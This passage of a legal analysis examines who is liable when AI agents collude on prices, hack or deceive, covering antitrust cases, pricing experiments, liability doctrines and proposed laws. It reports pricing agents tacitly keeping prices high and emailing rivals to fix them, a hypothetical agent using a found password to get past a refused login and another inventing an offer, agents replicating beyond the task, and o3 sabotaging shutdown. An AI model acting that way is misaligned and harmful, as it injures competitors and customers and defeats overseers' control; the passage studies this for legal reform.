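In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), hotel guests sued casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had licensed the same program, GuestRev, which recommended a price for each room. Hotels could let it post those prices automatically. Its vendor allegedly advertised that hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software. The trial judge found too few facts to support this, and the guests dropped the claim on appeal.

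The plaintiffs' remaining argument was that the licences themselves restrained trade, because room prices had risen. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. Nothing in a licence stopped a hotel from undercutting the others, and setting prices to maximise profit "is how one competes". The court compared the vendor to a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. Each hotel might start charging for a later check-out, but they would still compete for guests. The comparison is weaker for a vendor that tells every hotel what to charge, since the vendor can take account of how its advice to one affects the rest. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused in December 2025, according to Law360.

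The court left open two questions that matter for AI agents. The guests had not alleged that the vendor used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court said that sharing such data might change the analysis. It also did not decide whether a company restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to an outside firm. Using an agent that sets prices without approval is closer to handing over those decisions than to receiving a recommendation.

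The government's case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, did involve shared data. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that the company and its customers broke section 1 through two agreements, one to share confidential data, such as new leases and expected occupancy, and one to use software that they knew would align their rents. The software contained "guardrails" that overrode its normal calculations and tended to push rents up.

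RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, the software must now base each recommendation on the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage can train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It must also accept a monitor and remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. The company did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case against it continues, according to WSOC-TV.

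Nothing in the settlement would affect a landlord whose own AI agent reads competitors' advertised rents and learns not to undercut them.

### How agents can learn to keep prices up

Suppose the furniture maker and one rival sell similar stools that cost $10 each to make. If one charges less, some but not all of the other's customers switch to it. The figures below come from the demand formula in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024).

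| Furniture maker's price | Rival's price | Furniture maker's weekly profit | Rival's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19.20 | $19.20 | $338 | $338 |
| $16.60 | $19.20 | $410 | $202 |
| $14.70 | $14.70 | $223 | $223 |

A monopolist that owned both companies would charge $19.20. The competitive price is $14.70, because when both companies charge that, neither can earn more by changing its price alone.

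Both companies let AI agents set their prices, starting at $19.20. The furniture maker's agent tries $16.60 and earns an extra $72 that week. The rival's agent cuts its price in response, and both soon reach $14.70. The furniture maker now earns $115 a week less than it did at the start, which is more than the $72 it gained from the first cut. When the agents gradually raise their prices back to $19.20, profits recover. After a few such episodes, each agent has a record of price cuts followed by bad weeks, and it stops cutting prices. The agents have sent no messages, and nobody has told them to cooperate.

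### What the experiments found

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn such behaviour through Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method the simulated traders used. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. But they needed very long training and competitors could easily exploit them, so it was doubtful that companies would use them.

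Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models, which don't need that training. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They received their costs and up to 100 rounds of past results, but not the demand formula or the fact that their competitor was an AI system. They could leave notes for themselves but not contact each other.

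In 21 sessions, the agents' instructions stressed profit. In another 21, the instructions also mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Prices ended up above the competitive level in both groups. The agents told only about profit charged more and earned nearly as much as a monopolist. Those also told about lower prices charged, on average, the equivalent of $16.89 for a stool.

To find out why the agents set high prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the sessions and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by the equivalent of 39 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The agents' notes about avoiding price wars therefore helped cause the high prices.

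The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. Even with the instructions that stressed profit, a $1 cut by one agent led the other to cut by only about 10 cents on average in the next round. If that average also holds for large cuts, undercutting would have been profitable, and the agents were avoiding a price war that was unlikely to happen. Another experiment, in which agents with different instructions competed, supports this reading because the agent whose instructions mentioned lower prices charged less and earned more.

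In February 2026, the researchers reran the profit-focused sessions with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the average price was the equivalent of $17.90, still well above $14.70. Their follow-up work found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most such studies use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, and adds that there is little public data because companies only recently began using language models for pricing. Fish and colleagues varied the instructions and product quality, and prices stayed high, but both agents ran on the same model.

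The best real-world evidence concerns older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarises a study of German petrol stations. In places with only two competitors, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the idea that the programs learned to respond to each other, though some competitors may have used the same vendor.

### When the agents do talk

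In the vending-machine simulations that Harvard researchers ran with Andon Labs, some agents emailed their competitors and agreed on prices. Human managers who sent those emails would have committed a crime, but they could lawfully have arrived at the same prices by learning independently.

Under UETA, two programs can form a contract that no human has seen. A court could use similar reasoning to hold that two companies had made an illegal agreement through their agents, at least in a civil case. A criminal conviction would be harder to obtain. Glad argues that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system", so it makes no difference that an executive used an AI agent to coordinate with competitors. This argument covers an executive who wanted a cartel or knew about one, but not a manager who told an agent to run a vending machine profitably and never read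 the agent's email.

Glad also suggests that a language model could be the hub of a conspiracy. By default, many AI providers train their models on what users type. If competitors enter confidential prices, knowing that the model will use them to advise the others, prosecutors could argue that the competitors agreed to share those prices. But prosecutors would have to prove that the competitors knew how the model would use the prices, and independent purchases of the same model would not be enough under *Gibson*.

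### The California and New York laws

California amended its antitrust law through AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. The statute defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. If both furniture makers use the same commercial AI model, and it reads competitors' prices, the model arguably meets this definition. But using a common pricing algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if a company coerces another into adopting the algorithm's recommended price.

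The ban on coercion does not require an agreement. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) notes that the statute does not define "coerce". Someone might argue that an agent coerces a competitor by answering every price cut with a price war. That would stretch the word a long way, since companies have long responded to price cuts with their own.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit (Alston & Bird, 2025). This could help customers obtain an agent's logs, but they would still have to prove a conspiracy at trial. A companion law raises the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million.

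New York's law, in force since December 2025, goes further but covers only rental housing. According to Paul, Weiss' *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents*, the law treats landlords as having made an illegal agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove an actual agreement. Rosenberg & Estis' *Algorithmic Pricing* describes such software as collecting other owners' information and combining it to make recommendations. Whether this includes a landlord's own agent that gathers rents from public adverts depends on how courts read the definition.

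The FTC can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but courts have limited this power too. In a 1984 case about petrol additives, the federal appeals court for New York held that the agency had to show something such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason for the conduct. An AI agent that avoids price cuts because they lose money has an obvious business reason.

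### Would a ban punish ordinary competition?

In 1962, the law professor Donald Turner gave the classic argument against banning conscious parallelism. A court can order companies to stop talking to each other, but it cannot sensibly order them to set prices as if they had no competitors. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Gibson* that antitrust law does not require a business to ignore information just because its competitors have it too.

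The stool example shows how hard it would be to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition. If the rival charges $16.60, the furniture maker earns the most that week by charging about $15.50. A cut to $14.70 gives up some of that week's profit, so it might be a punishment, but the agent might also expect the rival to cut again. A rule against responding to price cuts would ban price matching, one of the main ways competition lowers prices.

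Turner's argument is weaker for software, because a court can order a company to redesign a program more easily than it can tell a manager what to think. The RealPage settlement already requires this kind of redesign for shared tools. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites research showing that design also affects prices, which can depend on whether an algorithm learns only from the prices it charged or also from what other prices would have earned.

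But a company may not know which design to choose. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, harmless-looking changes in wording had large effects, while an instruction to value early profits more, which should encourage undercutting, barely changed prices. The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and its answer was no. A seller who relied on that answer could still charge too much, and a fine would punish them for something they had tried to avoid. An order to change the software would be fairer to the seller but would not compensate customers who had already overpaid.

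## How responsibility can be avoided through an agent

A seller who installs a pricing agent and later finds that its prices are too high has benefited from a gap in the law by accident. Another seller, whose customers also overpay, might use the gap deliberately, by reading the research on AI pricing and buying the same agent because it will probably keep prices high without an agreement between sellers.

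Planning to exploit a legal gap through an agent is usually risky, because the plan can supply the required state of mind that would otherwise be missing. It therefore works only if the result is lawful even when someone wants it, as with high prices, or if nobody can prove the plan or find the planner.

### Choosing not to look

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who uses AI agents instead of staff. One collects market data from websites, another searches patent databases for product ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors. Nobody supervises them, so they may have broken websites' terms, infringed patents or misled investors without the founder knowing. This founder is only delegating, but another might deliberately avoid checking what the agents did, because knowing could make them liable.

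Courts resist this by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. The leading American case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Global-Tech's subsidiary Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying, and the lawyer missed SEB's patent. The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha had been wilfully blind. Wilful blindness requires more than recklessness, because the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

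A general suspicion that an agent will break some law may not meet the first requirement. Suppose the founder's agent writes 200 forecasts a year, and the founder thinks each has a 1% chance of containing an invented sales figure. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The founder believes that the agent will probably send out a false forecast this year, but that any particular forecast is very unlikely to be false. If an investor sues over one forecast, the outcome depends largely on whether the court defines the relevant fact as "this forecast is false" or "my agent sends out false forecasts". The first definition is more natural when the charge concerns a single statement.

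The second requirement, deliberate action, is also a problem because leaving logs unread is not obviously an action. Deleting them would count, as would telling the agent to leave its sources out of its reports. Patent judges have disagreed about whether a standing policy of not looking counts. In 2019 a federal judge in Texas let a case proceed on the allegation that the electronics company HTC told employees not to read other companies' patents, but other judges have rejected similar allegations. The *Model Penal Code* does not require deliberate action, so a prosecutor in a state that follows it would have to prove only the founder's awareness of a high probability.

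The doctrine works best after a specific warning and does little against a founder who has never been warned. If an investor complains that a forecast listed an imaginary customer, and the founder responds by switching off the agent's logs, a jury could easily find that both requirements were met.

Civil law can impose a duty to stay informed. Blycha and colleagues note that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves about their company, and conclude that directors ought to know about harm from AI agents that staff use without permission, even if the directors have never heard of those agents. But directors generally owe this duty to the company, so an outsider harmed by an agent usually cannot sue them for breaching it.

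A plaintiff can also focus on a decision the company knowingly made, as LASST does in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. California separately sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over that incident and other alleged attacks. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety.

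### Dividing the knowledge

Brinsa gives an example in which an employee asks an AI agent to help with a customer complaint, wanting only a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent emails someone's private information to the customer. The employee, employer and developer each made a choice that contributed to the disclosure, but none of them chose to disclose the information.

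A company could create this situation on purpose by getting the model, the agent software and the hosting from three suppliers, under contracts that discourage them from sharing reports of misbehaviour. Even without such a plan, the technology is moving in this direction. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a primary agent splits a request into tasks and passes them to specialised agents, often built by different companies. She argues that the liability rules now taking shape still assume a single agent.

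*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents from other companies and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI tells the user that their network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the route. Arbel and colleagues add that even people with no bad intentions have a reason to keep the AI agents they make or use hard to trace, because each agent exposes them to possible liability.

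Criminal law offers limited help, because courts do not combine what separate companies know, and a conspiracy charge requires an agreement to do something unlawful. However, a contract that stops a supplier from passing on incident reports could count as a deliberate action to avoid knowledge.

Negligence law is more useful because each company is responsible for taking care over its own part, even if nobody sees the whole. It also partly helps victims who cannot tell who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose shot hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. Someone harmed by a group of agents could make the same argument, but in *Summers* both hunters were in court and had been careless. In a chain of a dozen agents, some of the companies may have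 done nothing wrong.

### Companies without people

Even a victim who traces an agent to its operator may find that the operator is abroad, out of money or dead. An operator can also plan to disappear by setting up a company with very little money, letting the company's agent trade, taking out the profits and dissolving the company.

Company law gives creditors several remedies when a company has dissolved or can't pay its debts. They can generally sue a Delaware corporation for three years after it dissolves, and its shareholders may have to return what they received. A court can also reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors. In extreme cases it can "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay the company's debts, though the company's lack of money is rarely enough by itself to justify this.

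Most of these remedies require the victim to find the owners. Arbel and colleagues note that the document that creates a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) does not have to name them, and that federal rules on reporting ownership now exempt companies formed in the United States. A subpoena to the company's bank may still identify the owners.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that an LLC does not need human owners. Its internal rules come mostly from a private operating agreement. A founder could write an agreement that requires the LLC to follow a program's decisions, then transfer assets to the LLC and resign as its only member. If the state's law dissolves an LLC that has no members, the founder could create two LLCs and make each the sole member of the other. The program would then control a legal person, even though the program itself is not a legal person.

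Matthew Scherer replies that Bayern misreads the statutes, because legislators assumed that an LLC would have people behind it. Bayern's method would not work for an ordinary Delaware corporation, whose directors must be natural persons. Lynn LoPucki takes the possibility of businesses run by algorithms seriously and wants to ban them, because he thinks they would be useful mainly for crime.

Resigning would not protect a founder who set up the company to defraud people, because the founder committed the crime before resigning. The case is harder if the founder had honest plans and the program causes harm years later. The victim could sue the LLC and seize whatever it owns, which is better than if the program had no company to sue. But there would be nobody to imprison, and the program might have spent the money.

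In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would openly permit such companies as "non-human corporations", in which human shareholders are optional. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous type would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. President Javier Milei argues that a defined legal category would give regulators a named entity to pursue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replies that removing the accountable human creates the gap that company law exists to prevent. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called the plan a laboratory of artificial impunity.

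Milei is right that a registered company is easier to find than an anonymous program. But the promoter's guarantee may offer little protection if it covers only obligations that arise from forming the company, because most of the harm would come later.

### Software that nobody owns

Tornado Cash shows what can happen when developers give up all control of their software. It is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user might deposit 100 ether in a shared pool, receive a password and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. If enough people use the pool, outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. Developers including Roman Storm uploaded the programs in 2019. The next year, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, they permanently removed everyone's ability, including their own, to change or delete the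 pools.

North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and in August 2022 the US Treasury placed it on a sanctions list. Six users sued. The main statute, from 1977, lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Willett held for the Fifth Circuit that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally exclude others. Tornado Cash's pools failed this test because nobody could exclude anyone from them. They kept running despite the sanctions, and even the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. The trial judge had compared the programs to vending machines, but the appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). Willett left it to Congress to update the statute.

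The Treasury did not appeal. It told the trial court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March, and presented this as its own discretionary choice (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2025). The developers still risked criminal liability. In 2025 a jury convicted Storm on a money-transmitting charge but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that he has asked the judge to acquit him.

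Giving up control therefore put the pools beyond the sanctions statute but did not protect Storm from prosecution for his own conduct. This result resembles the incentive Kolt fears in agency law, where less control can mean less liability. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* suggests the decision may have limited reach, because the groups behind many similar networks keep some control over them.

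Most AI agents are even further from the facts of *Van Loon*. The pools run on a public network whose users pay for each transaction, but an AI agent needs a lot of computing power, usually on a server that somebody owns and can switch off. This safeguard may not last. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

### Which copy did it?

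Suppose the furniture maker learns that its purchasing agent invented a competing offer. The company deletes the agent and starts a new copy with the same model, instructions and supplier accounts. If the new copy lies too, the company might say that this agent had never lied before.

The traditional common-law rule for dog bites raises a similar question, because an owner is strictly liable if they knew that the dog was dangerous. If each copy of an AI agent counted as a new dog, the company would never have the knowledge required for liability. A court should ask whether the feature that caused the first lie is still there. If the model and instructions have not changed, a warning about one copy applies to all of them. The answer is less clear when the developer has updated the model or the agent has built up its own memory.

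Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI system's action to the human responsible, from "thick" identification, which works out which AI systems form a single agent with stable, coherent goals. Thick identification would let the law penalise the agent itself. They think it is necessary because even careful owners cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do. To show why the boundaries between agents matter, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty's crimes and Betty does not care about her, punishment will not deter Betty. If they care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on.

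It is unclear which kind of twins AI copies resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. But telling the models this also made the shutdown sound more serious, which might explain the increase.

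CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) summarises a proposal for a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Humans own the A-corp and must disclose that they do, while AI systems run it. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the company's digital certificate, which an AI manager can share with other agents in limited form. Because agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, the manager has a reason to share control only with agents that share its goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will tend to run out of money. Courts could then count A-corps without having to decide how many agents are inside each one.

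The certificate would work well for contracts and payments, since a sawmill could refuse any order that lacked one. It would work much less well for break-ins and lies, because an agent needs no certificate to use a stolen password. An A-corp could also become another way to avoid paying. The furniture maker could put its purchasing agent in an A-corp that held only $5,000, and Arbel and colleagues would make human owners responsible only if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough, since people who want to hide would not sign up.

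### Suing the companies that can pay

One reply is that all these fears are overstated. Wealthy companies run most of the capable agents, and they have known addresses, as well as money and reputations to protect. They also tend to keep records of who used their systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, nobody had to search for an anonymous operator. Desai and Riedl similarly argue that existing technical and commercial systems already constrain much of what agents can do, and that responsibility should stay with people and the companies that deploy the agents.

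This is a good answer to the fear of ownerless agents, at least for now. It works less well against deliberate ignorance and divided knowledge, because a company that is easy to sue can still win the case, as OpenAI may against LASST.

The reply also does not cover models that anyone can download. In one version of their story about the home network, Arbel and colleagues imagine a criminal who has a GPT model direct fifteen copies of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model. OpenAI might have records of the GPT account, but if the criminal had used only Qwen, on a home computer, no AI company would have any records to hand over.

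## Repairs enacted and proposed

Most repairs that legislators and scholars have proposed deal with cases where the people who built and ran the AI agent are known, but nobody had the state of mind that the law requires. These cases are easier than those involving an untraceable criminal.

The furniture maker's purchasing agent is a useful test for these repairs. It found a password in an old email, logged in to a rival's trade portal and copied the rival's price list, though nobody had told it to. Suppose its logs show that the portal denied it access twice before it looked for a password, and that the rival spent $50,000 investigating the break-in and securing the portal.

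### Barring the excuse

California has enacted the simplest repair. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, passed as AB 316 and in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue as a defence in a civil lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill, traced the idea to Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. The industry group TechNet objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed.

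That reply also explains why the law does little to help the rival. A defence lets a defendant escape liability after the plaintiff has proved a claim, as when someone who admits throwing a punch proves self-defence. But California's hacking law requires the plaintiff to prove that the defendant acted knowingly, so the furniture maker doesn't need a defence until the rival has proved that. It can point out that the rival has no evidence that anyone knew. The rival might argue that the ban also excludes evidence that the agent acted alone, but excluding that evidence would not prove that a person knew. LASST faces the same difficulty in its case against OpenAI.

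AB 316 matters more in a negligence claim. An independent person's unexpected act can break the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, and AB 316 prevents the furniture maker from arguing that its software was such a person. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee expected the bill to go further and stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, but the final statute still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The furniture maker therefore cannot argue that the agent, rather than the company, did it, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected a purchasing agent to try an old password. Judges will have to separate these two arguments, which will often rely on the same facts.

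### Judging people by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin would change what a plaintiff has to prove. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule makes a human liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead be liable for failing to act reasonably. Where the law already demands more than reasonable conduct, as it does of trustees and financial advisers, that stricter duty would also apply to an AI system's work.

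One proposal for defamation law compares a language model to a defectively designed product, because asking whether a model acted with actual malice makes no sense. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test for false accusations, filter them out and keep updating the system. A warning label would not excuse a careless design. A person who asks a model for damaging claims about someone and publishes the answer would still be subject to ordinary defamation law and have a duty to check the claims.

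The approach extends easily to hacking, though it is not among their examples. The rival would have to show that the furniture maker was careless in giving the agent a whole mailbox, including old passwords, without limiting what it could log in to. Recent incidents make such a risk easier to foresee. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) report in *AI Gone Rogue* that Anthropic's models got into the live systems of three organisations during security tests. But those models were being tested on hacking, and a furniture maker might reasonably expect a purchasing agent to behave differently. A bill in Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act, could clarify what counts as careful. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish standards for securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).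 A company that ignored those standards would struggle to show that it had been careful.

Ayres and Balkin also write that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. A reasonableness test does not quite achieve this. If a human buyer had used the password to help the furniture maker, the company would generally be liable even if it had trained the buyer well. If an AI agent had done the same, a careful company would owe nothing under the reasonableness test. To treat the two alike, courts would have to follow Ayres and Balkin's other comparison, to an employer's automatic liability for its employees, and stop asking whether the company was careless.

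The approach is harder to defend in criminal law because the manager would go to prison and, unlike the software, has liberty to protect. Courts also could not make this change to the CFAA on their own, since Congress deliberately chose the word "intentionally" to protect careless people.

### Reading intent from what the agent did

Gervais and Nay would have courts infer intent from the agent's conduct. The agent's conduct at the trade portal supports such an inference, because it was refused access, searched for a way around the refusal, chose a password that worked, and left with the information it was looking for. A court that followed this approach could treat the entry as intentional when deciding whether to compensate the rival, and attribute it to the furniture maker.

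This improves on a test of carelessness because it separates a break-in from an accident. If the rival had left its price list on an open web page and the agent had followed a link to it, the furniture maker might have been just as careless with its mailbox, but the logs would contain nothing resembling a plan to get past a barrier. The distinction could matter for punitive damages, which courts reserve for the worst conduct.

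The second step is difficult because the logs are evidence of what the agent was trying to do, and a court still needs a reason to attribute that intent to the furniture maker. If the reason is that the company deployed the agent and stood to gain, the company is liable for every intentional act of its software, however careful the company was. That is close to strict liability, except that the rival must also pay experts to interpret the logs. The result would also vary with the agent's competence. An agent that guessed the password on its first attempt would leave weaker evidence of purpose than one that needed several, even though the rival's loss would be the same.

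Good records would help under any of these approaches. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill mainly about shutting down dangerous systems, would require companies to preserve evidence, including the model itself, after certain incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. With the model preserved, investigators could rerun the agent.

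### Liability without fault

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued since 2024 that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be strictly liable for harm those systems cause, meaning they would pay for it even if they had taken reasonable care.

Strict liability might reduce harm as well as compensate victims. Suppose a developer sells a purchasing agent to 10,000 businesses and takes every precaution a court would expect, but each year one agent in a thousand still breaks into somebody's computer, at an average cost to the victim of $50,000. The ten break-ins cost $500,000 in total. The developer pays none of this under negligence law but all of it under strict liability, which adds $50 to the cost of serving each customer. Now suppose its engineers think of an unusual safeguard that costs $200,000 a year and would prevent half the break-ins. Under strict liability, the developer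 would save $250,000 a year in damages by using it. It has no such incentive under negligence law, because no court would call it careless for not thinking of the safeguard.

Strict liability works less well for disasters so large that the developer could not pay for them. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs twice that or a hundred times that. Weil proposes that courts charge for this risk in smaller cases by adding punitive damages, even if nobody acted maliciously. Suppose that for every 10,000 ordinary break-ins, one agent shuts down a power grid and causes $20 billion of damage that its developer cannot pay. Each ordinary break-in then carries $2 million of unpaid risk, and the court would add about that much to the award.

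The arithmetic depends on a probability that nobody knows. The award in this example would also be forty times the rival's loss, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. A legislature could avoid part of the problem by charging developers a fee in advance.

Judges could in theory impose strict liability on AI makers without new legislation, as they already do for activities such as blasting. But they also consider how valuable the activity is to the community. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

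Legislators have therefore made several proposals. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The rival is such a third party because it never bought the agent or agreed to its terms. Stanciuc adds that the act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

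The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would adapt product liability law to AI systems. It covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, so the rival could use it. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer that a design defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if such incidents ordinarily result from a design defect and this one was not due solely to other causes. That would help the rival, which cannot inspect the model. The developer would reply that the cause was the furniture maker's habit of leaving passwords in its email. According to the committee, those who deploy an AI system would be liable if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it, but the furniture maker did neither. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes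 Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, which raises questions of fairness.

Both bills concentrate liability on the developer. This makes sense when only the developer could have trained a safer model, but it makes less sense here, where the furniture maker chose the mailbox and kept the price list. A business that never pays for its agent's break-ins has little reason to limit the agent's access. The developer could try to recover part of the cost from the furniture maker through their contract. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complains that developers already use such contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or fix the model.

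Other proposals for strict liability are too narrow to help the rival whose price list the agent copied, because they cover only graver harms. The institute's model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), covers only catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable ones. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm, the law professor who compared OpenAI's agents to employees, proposed strict liability for serious injury or death connected to an AI cyberattack.

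### The European directives

Unlike the American bills, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive has been enacted. Member states had to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. A court assessing whether an AI system is defective can consider how the system continues to learn after its release. If a manufacturer withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

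Even so, the directive would give the rival nothing for the $50,000 it spent on securing its trade portal. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. The directive excludes property used solely for work, and data used for work even if the data also have a private use. If the same agent had got into a customer's home computer and wiped the family photographs, the customer could claim the restoration cost from the agent's manufacturer.

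In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The presumption would have helped people who could prove carelessness but could not trace its effects through a complicated model. The rival, by contrast, knows exactly how the agent got in but still has to prove that somebody was at fault.

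### Extending hacking law to developers and operators

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said that if an AI agent crashes a hospital or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible." The next day, he and Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

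The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a US Senate bill that would create two forms of liability, each both criminal and civil. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both. Senator Murphy said executives might go to prison.

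The developer clause would replace the missing intent with something close to negligence. In the trade-portal case, the rival would no longer have to show that the developer intended the agent to enter anything. The developer probably should have known that a general-purpose agent with access to email can use a password it finds there. The dispute would be about safeguards, such as making the agent ask before it uses any login its user has not approved. OpenAI would be in a weaker position under this clause than under the present CFAA, because it was measuring its models' hacking ability and would have difficulty denying that it knew they had some.

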